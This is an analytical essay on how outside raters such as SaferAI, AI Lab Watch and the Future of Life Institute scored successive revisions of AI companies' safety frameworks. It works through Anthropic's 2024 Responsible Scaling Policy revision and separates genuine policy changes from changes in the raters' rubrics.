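# What repeated outside ratings show about the direction of AI companies' safety policy revisions

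## Safety frameworks, the outside raters, and why a score can change

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so.

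Developers also revise these policies. Anthropic alone published eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, and several outside bodies scored the big developers more than once over the same period. A lower score after a revision sometimes means the developer weakened its policy, as readers tend to assume, but a score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the policy.

### What a framework contains and why companies revise it

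Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it posed a severe risk. In biology and chemistry, for example, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Each threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In practice, safeguards mean security that stops outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

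The remaining part of a framework is governance, which covers who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and advises the leadership, which can also decide without the group. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant training and deployment decisions. Many frameworks also include a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or deployment if a model reaches a danger threshold before adequate safeguards exist. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

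*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, in which a framework is a policy that outlines a company's risk management and also justifies why those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. A company that lists sensible safeguards but never argues that they suffice will score poorly with a rater who applies this definition.

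All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. OpenAI described the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own policy. Companies usually revise their policies because they have learned something. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it was updating the policy to reflect the lessons of the past year, and OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also cited the behaviour of rivals, reasoning that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, so a company that holds back alone may achieve little.

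Developers now have a legal motive as well. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for a framework that meets set criteria. These rules give developers a reason to write down processes that were missing, but also to avoid promises precise enough to break. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate compliance document alongside the main policy, so raters have to choose which one to read. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's RSP rather than its compliance framework, which they considered less comprehensive.

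Companies have a strong incentive to describe their revisions as improvements. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment without change logs and stated reasons. Outside ratings are one way to try to tell the difference.

### Three raters

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, applies risk-management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported its first ratings, which drew on everything the companies had made public, including research papers. *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (Semafor, 2025) covered the second round, in which SaferAI read only the companies' safety frameworks and scored them in percentages against 65 criteria. SaferAI's own researchers do the scoring and check one another's work.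 They assess whether a commitment is present and how specific it is, but do not judge whether the process behind it would work. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of one company it rates, the Emirati firm G42.

AI Lab Watch is the project of a single analyst, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scores companies on their overall safety practice, including their research output as well as their frameworks. He also reviews particular revisions on the project's blog. The subtitle of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". This verdict covers both how the framework changed and how good it now is, which a single score cannot do.

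The third rater is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades companies in six domains, one of which, Safety Frameworks, covers their published policies. FLI's staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades. In the fourth edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

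These raters are not fully independent. FLI takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and builds on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel does all the grading. In another domain, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If SaferAI and FLI both mark a company down for its framework, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be.

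Raters can also disagree sharply because they look at different things. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the divergence to their focus on explicit commitments in the framework, where Meta's text is more definite and Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion.

### Framework versions and rating rounds

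The table lists the versions of five companies' frameworks alongside the rating rounds, up to July 2026. An empty cell means the company published no new version in that period. The most recent dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from FLI, and most of Anthropic's dates come from its own changelog. The version number for Anthropic's 26 May 2026 framework comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, and the 8 July version comes from the 3.4 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

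| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Rating rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 1.0 (19 Sep) | Beta (18 Dec) | | | | |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | | | 1.0 (May) | | | |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 2.0 (15 Oct) | | | | | SaferAI, first ratings (2 Oct) and Anthropic rescored (Oct); FLI, first edition (Dec) |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 2.1 (31 Mar); 2.2 (14 May) | 2 (15 Apr) | 2.0 (Feb) | First version (Feb) | Draft (Feb) | |
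| Jul–Dec 2025 | | | 3.0 (Sep) | 1.1 (14 Jul) | Final (20 Aug) | SaferAI, second round (17 Jul); FLI, second edition (Jul); AI Lab Watch, last update (15 Sep); FLI, third edition (Dec) |
| Jan–Jul 2026 | 3.0 (24 Feb); 3.1 (2 Apr); 3.2 (29 Apr); 3.3 (26 May); 3.4 (8 Jul) | | 3.1 (17 Apr) | Scaling Framework 2 (7 Apr) | | FLI, fourth edition (Jul, evidence to 3 Jun); SaferAI, update (Jul) |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded OpenAI and xAI in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and again in the June 2026 edition. By FLI's own record, neither company replaced its framework in between, so something other than a revision changed their grades.

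Anthropic published four versions of its safety framework between those two editions, so the change in its grade cannot be attributed to any one of them. The grading sheet for the 2026 edition lists version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the evidence cutoff.

### What can move a score

The obvious cause of a score change is a revision to the policy's text, such as when a company drops a commitment, adds a threshold or names a responsible officer. Most readers want a rating to measure this kind of change.

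The evidence or the company's conduct can also change while the framework's text stays the same. xAI answered FLI's questionnaire for the earlier editions but not for the fourth, so the panel had less evidence. xAI also released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, after committing in its framework to share such results. A rater who counts conduct may lower a company's score for that. SaferAI's method since 2025 takes the framework at face value, so the same lapse does not change the score.

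A score can also change because the rater changes its rubric, which is the criteria, weights and scale it uses to turn evidence into a score. SaferAI switched from a five-point scale to percentages, and from rating all public documents to rating only the frameworks. FLI has kept most of its indicators and added two in 2026, both outside the Safety Frameworks domain. But FLI sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each panelist decides what matters most. If the panelists come to care more about pause commitments than they did six months earlier, the rubric has in effect changed even though the list of indicators has not.

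A score can also change when a panel's members change, because raters grade differently. In a hypothetical panel, six experts give a company an average of 2.30 on FLI's numerical scale. If an expert who gave 3.0 is replaced by one who gives 2.0, the average drops to 2.13 even though the policy, the evidence and the criteria are the same. FLI reports one new panelist in 2026 and an otherwise largely unchanged panel.

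Even the same rater can score the same text differently. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed grading frameworks from A to F in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), but warned that the six quality tiers might be hard to tell apart. SaferAI's scale has the same problem. In the middle of its range, a criterion's score moves in steps of 25 points, and Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage earns 25% or 50%. The 65 criteria are not weighted equally, but if they were, one such judgment would shift the overall score by about 0.4 points, and ten in the same direction would shift it by about 4. This is a reason to be cautious about small changes in the overall percentage.

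A one-step drop in a letter grade may reflect a large fall in the score or a tiny one, so the numerical scores are the better guide wherever a rater publishes them. On FLI's scale, a C+ begins at 2.3. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in 2026 with an overall score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the cutoff.

### Separating the policy from the rubric

Suppose a company revises its framework and the rater rebuilds the rubric before scoring the new version. The published scores then compare the old policy on the old rubric with the new policy on the new one, and two things have moved at once. A little arithmetic pulls them apart:

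total change = [new policy on new rubric − old policy on new rubric] + [old policy on new rubric − old policy on old rubric]

The first bracket is the policy effect, the change in score that comes from revising the framework while the rubric stays fixed. The second is the rubric effect, the change that comes from revising the rubric while the framework stays fixed. The two brackets always add up to the published change, because the old policy's score on the new rubric has a minus sign in one and a plus sign in the other, so it cancels.

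Here is an example with invented figures on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 44 | 36 |
| New policy | no score | 40 |

The published score fell 4 points, from 44 to 40. The old policy scores 36 under the new rubric, so the policy revision raised the score by 4 (40 − 36) and the rubric change lowered it by 8 (36 − 44). The company tightened its policy, but its score went down because the rater had become stricter. Someone with only the two published scores would get the direction of the policy change wrong, and could not correct the mistake without the 36.

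To separate the effect of a policy change from the effect of a rubric change, the rater has to score the old framework on the new rubric. This like-for-like rescoring uses the same rubric for both versions and, ideally, the same raters. With the same raters, any difference in how harshly the old and new panels score is counted in the rubric effect and doesn't distort the policy effect. A rater who also scores conduct has to judge both versions against the same record of conduct, or a scandal between two editions of the rating will look like a worse policy.

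The rater could instead compare both versions on the old rubric, and might get a different answer. If the new policy had scored 43 there (again an invented figure), the policy effect would be a loss of 1 by the old standard, against a gain of 4 by the new one. This can happen when a company drops fixed thresholds and starts publishing regular risk reports, and the new rubric rewards reports more than the old one did. Economists face the same problem when they choose between last year's prices and this year's to measure growth in output. If both rubrics give the same sign, the direction of the revision is fairly certain. If they do not, the revision tightened some things and loosened others, and the overall verdict depends on which changes one thinks matter more.

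So measuring the policy effect requires scoring at least one old framework again on the current scale. A published series of scores includes the new score only if the rater chose to produce it, and later sections cover whether each of the three raters did.

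## One revision scored twice on the same scale: SaferAI and Anthropic's October 2024 policy

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. On 15 October, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0. On 23 October, SaferAI gave Anthropic a new score and, in its headline, called the update a step backwards. The two scores use the same scale and are three weeks apart, so they are about as close to a like-for-like comparison as the public record offers.

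### How SaferAI scored companies in 2024

SaferAI's scale ran from 0, for no risk management at all, to 5, and only a score above 4 counted as strong. SaferAI assessed how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, and plans to reduce them. For identification, it wanted companies to draw on the existing literature and do open-ended red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find flaws nobody has thought of yet. For mitigation, it wanted concrete safeguards, with evidence that they would be enough.

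SaferAI considered the middle part, risk tolerance and analysis, the most important. It wanted each company to first state how much risk it would accept, as a number equal to probability times severity. To use invented figures, a company might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The company would then work through the ways its model could cause such an event and pair capability thresholds with safeguards, such as the level of security required once the model reaches a given capability. No company had published such a number in 2024.

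SaferAI argues that companies should state a risk tolerance because every capability threshold already contains one, whether or not it is written down. Two people who disagree about whether safeguards are adequate may both put the chance of catastrophe at about 5% and differ only on whether that is acceptable. A threshold with no stated probability hides that disagreement. SaferAI pointed to nuclear power, where the early risk estimates were poor but publishing them let outsiders criticise and improve them.

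None of the six companies came near 4. Chow reported that Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and the French company Mistral were "very weak", and xAI got 0. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said this was because xAI had published barely anything about risk management. The researchers didn't attack any models themselves, so a company could change its score a good deal just by rewriting a document.

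### The second score

Campos told Chow that SaferAI would update xAI's grade if the company published something. SaferAI planned to do the same for any company that changed its policy. When version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy came out, SaferAI noted that its ratings did not yet cover it. It reassessed the policy on 23 October and lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

SaferAI mainly criticized Anthropic for moving from precise definitions to vague descriptions. The new policy described the capabilities Anthropic wanted to detect and the goals its safeguards should meet, but gave little detail on the tests or safeguards. SaferAI thought this amounted to asking the public to trust Anthropic. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology and Anthropic's practice matured, and it worried that a company under competitive pressure would use the added flexibility to keep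 scaling. These criticisms concern the second and third parts of the rubric, analysis and mitigation.

Indirect but fairly good evidence suggests that SaferAI used the same criteria both times. SaferAI treated rescoring a company as separate from revising its own method, and it left the revision for a later round, in which it hoped to add internal governance. The rubric that Stelling and colleagues describe does include governance, but it dates from 2025. If the criteria did not change during those three weeks, the policy revision accounts for the whole drop of 0.3.

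### What Anthropic rewrote

Both versions use AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Higher levels require stronger safeguards. In both 2023 and 2024 Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, so the question was what would move a model to ASL-3 and what Anthropic would then have to do.

The table compares the two texts on the points relevant to SaferAI's criticism. "Effective compute" is a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, so a fourfold increase can come from more chips, better algorithms, or both.

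| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy threshold | 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks | Fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's work at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| Weapons threshold | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
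| When to test again | After every 4x increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | After a 4x increase, or once 6 months of other improvements have built up |
| Safety margin | Tests trigger about 6x in effective compute before the dangerous level | Model must be unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances |
| Red-teaming before an ASL-3 release | World-class experts, probably many dozens of hours per topic, fail to get dangerous help | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently |
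| Logs of model use at ASL-3 | Kept at least 30 days | "Any necessary retention" |

SaferAI's own example, the autonomy threshold, is the clearest case. Anthropic (2023) defined early signs of self-replication as a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks listed in an appendix, so anyone who saw a result of 60% could say the model had crossed the line. Under version 2.0, an outsider would have to argue that the model could replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic could reasonably disagree. Version 2.0 does equate "dramatic acceleration" with roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year, but that figure describes what would happen to the whole field, and nobody can run it as a test on a model.

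The capability threshold also rose, from early signs that a model can copy itself to the ability to do a researcher's job, which takes a much more capable model. Anthropic partly offset this with an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By that checkpoint, Anthropic aimed "to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. Version 1.0 had required those security measures before the model could be trained at all. Stein-Perlman, of AI Lab Watch, agreed that the capability threshold had become much higher and the policy vaguer, though he doubted that the old thresholds had ever been precisely defined.

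Version 2.0 also drops the numerical safety margin. Under version 1.0, a model that falls just short of triggering the tests would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the truly dangerous level. The next test comes at four times, so Anthropic should catch the problem before the model gets there. An outsider could check that logic and ask whether six was a big enough margin. Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold interval but replaces the sixfold margin with a judgment about what counts as a surprising advance.

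In a footnote, Anthropic confirmed SaferAI's reading of the red-teaming criterion, saying that it does not set "the exact red-teaming protocol". Anthropic left out the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark because, it argued, the right pass mark depends on how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards).

SaferAI's criticism is weaker for weapons. Version 1.0 had no number there either, and its threshold, "substantially increase the risk", was very vague. Version 2.0 at least specifies who would receive the help, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, and what they could do with it. I would call this row of the table an improvement.

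It is hard to say whether the revision strengthened or weakened the security commitments. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security and related work, a more concrete figure than these policies usually contain, and listed recognised security standards to follow. But in version 1.0 it had promised that even states could not steal the model's weights "without significant expense", and in version 2.0 it put state programmes that specifically target Anthropic outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not help such attackers much.

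Version 2.0 also loosened a deadline. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, and its warning signs before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In version 2.0 it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds, and it promised to test against them before deploying a model that had passed the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic could therefore train such a model, and use what it learned from it, before the public knew what the ASL-4 thresholds were.

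### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's announcement, reposted as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, presented the revision as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" and said that the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards remained in place. Under the policy's three principles, safeguards should be proportional to the risk, with the strictest applied to the most dangerous models. They should also be iterative, because nobody can predict which measures will suit models far beyond today's, and exportable, so that other companies can adopt them and regulators can learn from them.

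The second principle is the strongest defence, because any fixed test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic admitted in version 1.0 that designing evaluations for dangerous capabilities was "a nascent area of research". It still held this view in 2026, writing in version 3.0 that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on evaluations or safeguards.

Version 1.0 was also less binding than its numbers made it look. If a model triggered the tests, Anthropic had to pause training, but it could then decide that the tests had been too cautious and write new ones, as long as it updated the published policy before training resumed. It promised to share results publicly "where possible", so outsiders had a clear standard but often lacked the data to apply it.

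Version 2.0 removed the numbers but shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. It drew on safety cases, the structured arguments that operators in other high-risk industries make to show that a system is safe enough to run. Anthropic must now argue in a Capability Report, with evidence, that a model is well below each threshold. If it can't, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This requirement is stricter than version 1.0's, if Anthropic applies it honestly. For example, if a model scored 45% on the old autonomy tasks because the tests were badly run, a strict reading of version 1.0 would leave it at ASL-2, even though version 1.0 also required Anthropic to try hard to draw out a model's full abilities. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would have to explain the score, and being unsure of the explanation would count against it.

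The difficulty is in that last condition, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that oversees the company's mission) see the decision before a deployment goes ahead. Anthropic committed to releasing key materials with sensitive parts removed and to seeking outside experts' views. An outsider can therefore read and criticise the reasoning afterwards, but can't hold the company to a standard it set in advance.

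I think Anthropic's reasons justify only some of what it removed. It makes sense not to tie the policy to a task list that might be obsolete in a year. But uncertainty about future models is no reason to drop the 30-day minimum for logs or the dozens of hours of expert red-teaming. Anthropic could have kept both as minimums and promised to do more if needed. It put a figure on its security staffing, so it evidently thought some numerical commitments were possible. SaferAI's objection that outsiders can verify less still holds.

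SaferAI's own framework supports part of Anthropic's approach, though. SaferAI asks companies to state mitigation objectives, and the new red-teaming criterion is one. It also wants companies to specify concrete measures for meeting those objectives, and to derive both from a numerical risk tolerance. Version 1.0 had more of the measures and version 2.0 has clearer objectives, but neither sets a risk tolerance. The 50% figure was a test score, not a statement of how much risk Anthropic would accept.

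### How far to trust the drop from 2.2 to 1.9

Unusually little besides the policy changed between the two scores. There was no new panel, and there was little time for a scandal or new research to affect the result. But this is one rater scoring one company, and the scorers knew which text was new. The difference of 0.3 is 6% of the scale, small enough that a few borderline judgments could produce it. My confidence in the direction comes mostly from comparing the two texts, where several of the losses are plain.

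The rubric also did not cover internal governance, which SaferAI acknowledged at the time. SaferAI was worried about double counting. Good governance makes a company better at identifying and reducing risks, so its effects might already show up elsewhere in the score.

That gap matters here because governance is where version 2.0 improved most, and the old rubric didn't cover most of the improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer and board approval of policy changes already existed, but version 1.0 promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches only as part of reaching ASL-3. In version 2.0 Anthropic committed to maintaining one, to protecting the people who use it from retaliation, and to letting complaints about the officer go to members of the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop current or former employees from raising safety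 concerns in public. Other additions include drills for incidents such as stolen weights, summaries of the capability and safeguards reports for ordinary staff, and reapproval of the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

Scoring governance as well might have reversed the verdict, though I wouldn't bet on it. If the three parts of the 2024 rubric counted equally, which may not be true, a 0.3 drop in the average means that Anthropic lost roughly 0.9 points in total across the three. With governance as a fourth part of the same weight, Anthropic's overall score would have risen only if its governance score improved by more than 0.9 out of 5. The new reporting channel and the limits on non-disparagement agreements are improvements, but version 1.0 already had a responsible officer who reported to the board every quarter.

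## SaferAI's percentage ratings since 2025 and the break with its earlier scale

SaferAI published its second round of ratings on 17 July 2025, using a rebuilt rubric that added the governance questions it had left out in 2024, split the assessment into 65 criteria and replaced the five-point scale with percentages. Anthropic got 35% and Google DeepMind 20%, and press coverage reported that both had scored lower than in October 2024. Both companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, but the lower scores don't show that the revisions made the policies worse, because SaferAI had also changed nearly everything about how it measured them.

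### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The rubric has four equally weighted parts. Risk identification covers the risks a company knows about, its search for unknown ones, and its account of how each risk could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds it derives from that. SaferAI wants each threshold for a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a model's score on a hacking test, to be paired with one for a key control indicator, a measure of whether the safeguards are good enough, such as how often jailbreaks succeed. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the company has to meet the control threshold. Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

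SaferAI scores a company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 10% if it barely acknowledges the criterion, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the best practice in the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for the frequency of its testing because it was the only company to tie new tests both to a fixed interval and to growth in computing power. A few criteria offer two ways to earn the full score, and SaferAI counts whichever score is higher. For example, a company that does little robust testing of its own can instead be scored on its use of outsiders who do.

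The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the score sheets that FLI, which uses SaferAI's ratings as evidence for its own index, posted in July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), two criteria make up the score for known risks. Anthropic has 50% for covering the risks that the research literature describes, and 10% for justifying the risks it leaves out. The two count equally:

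0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

That 30% has a weight of 40% within risk identification, so it contributes 12 points. Anthropic scored zero on the search for unknown risks, which has a weight of 20%. Its total for risk identification is 28%, so the other 16 points must come from its account of how risks turn into harm. Risk identification is a quarter of the overall score, so the 28% adds 7 points to Anthropic's overall score, 3 of them from the known-risks criteria.

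The weights differ a lot between criteria. Justifying exclusions counts for 5% of the overall score (half of 40% of a quarter), so moving from 25% to 50% on it raises the total by 1.25 points. The same increase for the expertise of a company's internal red team, which is three levels down in the hierarchy, raises the total by about a quarter of a point. A revision that adds a short list of excluded risks with reasons could therefore raise the score more than one that improves several minor procedures.

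One researcher scored the first three parts for every company, and a second scored governance. Two others reviewed the scores and the reasoning, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. Stelling and colleagues write that there was little substantial disagreement to begin with, but they don't report how often the reviewers differed. Having one person score three quarters of the rubric helps when comparing companies within a round, because the same reading applies to all of them. It helps less when comparing rounds, because if that person becomes stricter, every company's score falls and the policies seem to have got worse.

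### Did Anthropic and Google DeepMind really go down?

In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated no company better than "weak", whereas the year before it had rated Anthropic "moderate", with a score of 2.2 out of 5.

SaferAI gave no percentages in 2024, so comparing the two rounds requires converting the earlier scores, which were out of 5. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Meta had improved from 14% to 22%, and 14% equals a score of 0.7 multiplied by 20. The same conversion turns Anthropic's original 2.2 into 44% and the 1.9 it got after its October 2024 revision into 38%. Anthropic therefore fell 9 points from its original score, or 3 points from its score after the revision.

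There is little reason to assume, as the conversion does, that one point on the old scale equals 20 points on the new one. In 2024 SaferAI made broad judgments about a few large topics, while the new score averages 65 narrow items. Most companies never mention many of these items, and each omission counts as zero, so a policy that a reader would call middling can easily score near 30%.

The switch to reading only the frameworks also matters, and Stelling and colleagues call it "a significant shift". They thought that reading more widely might favour larger companies, and that one good experiment in a paper does not commit a company to repeating it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both publish a lot of safety research, so the switch probably lowered their scores without any change in their policies.

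Adding governance raised Anthropic's total score and lowered Google DeepMind's. Anthropic scored 48% for governance in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Its total was 35%, so the other three parts must have averaged about 31%. SaferAI also scored those three topics in 2024, and on them Anthropic fell further than the headline figures suggest. Google DeepMind scored 16% for governance and would have had a total of about 21% without it.

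SaferAI would have had to score the 2024 texts on the 2025 criteria to find out whether the revisions made the policies worse. The paper by Stelling and colleagues contains no such scores for Anthropic's version 1.0 or 2.0, or for Google DeepMind's original framework. It tracks only two revisions, both from the second half of 2025. It is therefore unknown whether changes to the frameworks themselves raised or lowered Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's ratings between October 2024 and July 2025, or by how much.

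Meta and xAI are different because neither had a framework in October 2024. The new rubric scores only frameworks, so both companies would have received 0% under it that year. Meta's policy effect is therefore the full 22 points. Its rubric effect is minus 14, because the new rubric would not have counted the other documents that earned Meta its 2024 score. Together they make the 8-point rise that MLex reported. xAI also had 0 under the old rubric, so its whole 18-point gain is a policy effect. Both policy effects come from publishing a framework at all, so they are little evidence of whether companies tighten a framework once they have one.

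### Revisions with no score on one side

Google DeepMind's July score of 20% applies to version 2.0 of its framework, the February 2025 revision. That version was fairly specific in places. It named three internal councils that would review decisions, listed four kinds of evidence to watch after a model's release, and gave a benchmark for AI that speeds up AI research (for example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress). SaferAI credited some of this, but there is no score for the May 2024 text on the same criteria, so the 20% doesn't show whether the February revision was an improvement.

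Anthropic made two smaller revisions that spring, dating version 2.1 to 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 to 14 May. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, both kept the original system of safety levels, the commitment to pause if adequate mitigations were not ready, and procedural promises such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2. The provisions that earned Anthropic its highest marks were already in version 2.0, including the officer (75%), the anonymous reporting channel with protection from retaliation (90%), and the testing schedule (100%). They would have earned the same marks in October 2024, so these marks do not reflect any change made in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

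The 100% score for testing shows another limit of the rubric. The criterion is whether a company specifies both a time interval and a compute trigger. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy already specified both, so it would presumably also have scored 100%, and doubling the interval in version 2.0 would not have lowered the score.

The effect of OpenAI's April 2025 revision is easier to see, even though SaferAI did not score the earlier version. Stelling and colleagues point out in a footnote that the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk. Version 2 scored 0% on identifying unknown risks. That group of criteria makes up 5% of the overall score, so if the beta version had earned, say, 50% there, removing the workstream would have lowered OpenAI's overall score by 2.5 points. The July score of 33% does not show this loss,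 and coverage at the time noted only that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place.

### Twelve frameworks in one paper

SaferAI's researchers published the full scoring as a paper in December 2025 and extended it to all twelve companies that had a framework. Anthropic led with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (25%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft (19%), Amazon (18%), xAI (17%), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18.5%. In the March 2026 version, Anthropic dropped to 34% and the median to 18%, while Cohere stayed at 8%.

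Scores on some criteria were low across the industry. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks, and the other four scored 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance that an outsider could check. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. When most companies are near zero on a criterion, a revision can hardly lower their scores but could raise them a good deal, so the rubric is better at registering new commitments than the loss of weak ones.

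Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion. It shows how much a company could gain just by copying what others have already put in writing. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They say leading developers might learn from the smaller ones, but they also suggest that a company with less capable models can make ambitious promises more easily because it faces less pressure to act on them.

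The ceiling has had three published values. The December 2025 results put it at 52%, a revised abstract at 54%, and the discussion chapter of the March 2026 version at 51%. At first sight this looks like scoring noise, or even like a slight weakening of the industry's best commitments. It is probably neither. The figures for the four parts explain the gap between 54% and 51%:

| | Ceiling behind 54% | Ceiling behind 51% |
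|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 47% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 53.75% | 51% |

Only the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation differs, and 28% can't be right. It is OpenAI's own score, the highest of any company, and the ceiling should be higher because other companies beat OpenAI on individual criteria. Meta, for instance, got 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words, against OpenAI's 50%. Matching Meta on that criterion alone would raise OpenAI's score for this part by about 2.3 points, to just over 30%. G42 got 90% for describing its security thresholds, against OpenAI's 10%. Someone seems to have entered the best company's total instead of the score for the combined best practices. The same mistake would explain December's 52%, in which the ceiling for this part was 30%,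 the score of Meta, then the leader. So 54% is the figure to use, and the fall to 51% isn't evidence about companies' policies or how consistently SaferAI scores them.

### Two revisions that SaferAI tracked

xAI and Google DeepMind replaced their frameworks while the team was working on the paper, so the researchers could compare old and new texts on the same criteria. For both companies they list only changes that lowered a score.

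In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version contains no such commitment and says only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaces the draft's promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing.

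Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, version 3.0, lost detail in several places:

| Topic | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Criterion with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Four named kinds of evidence, including misuse incidents and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Safety case | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
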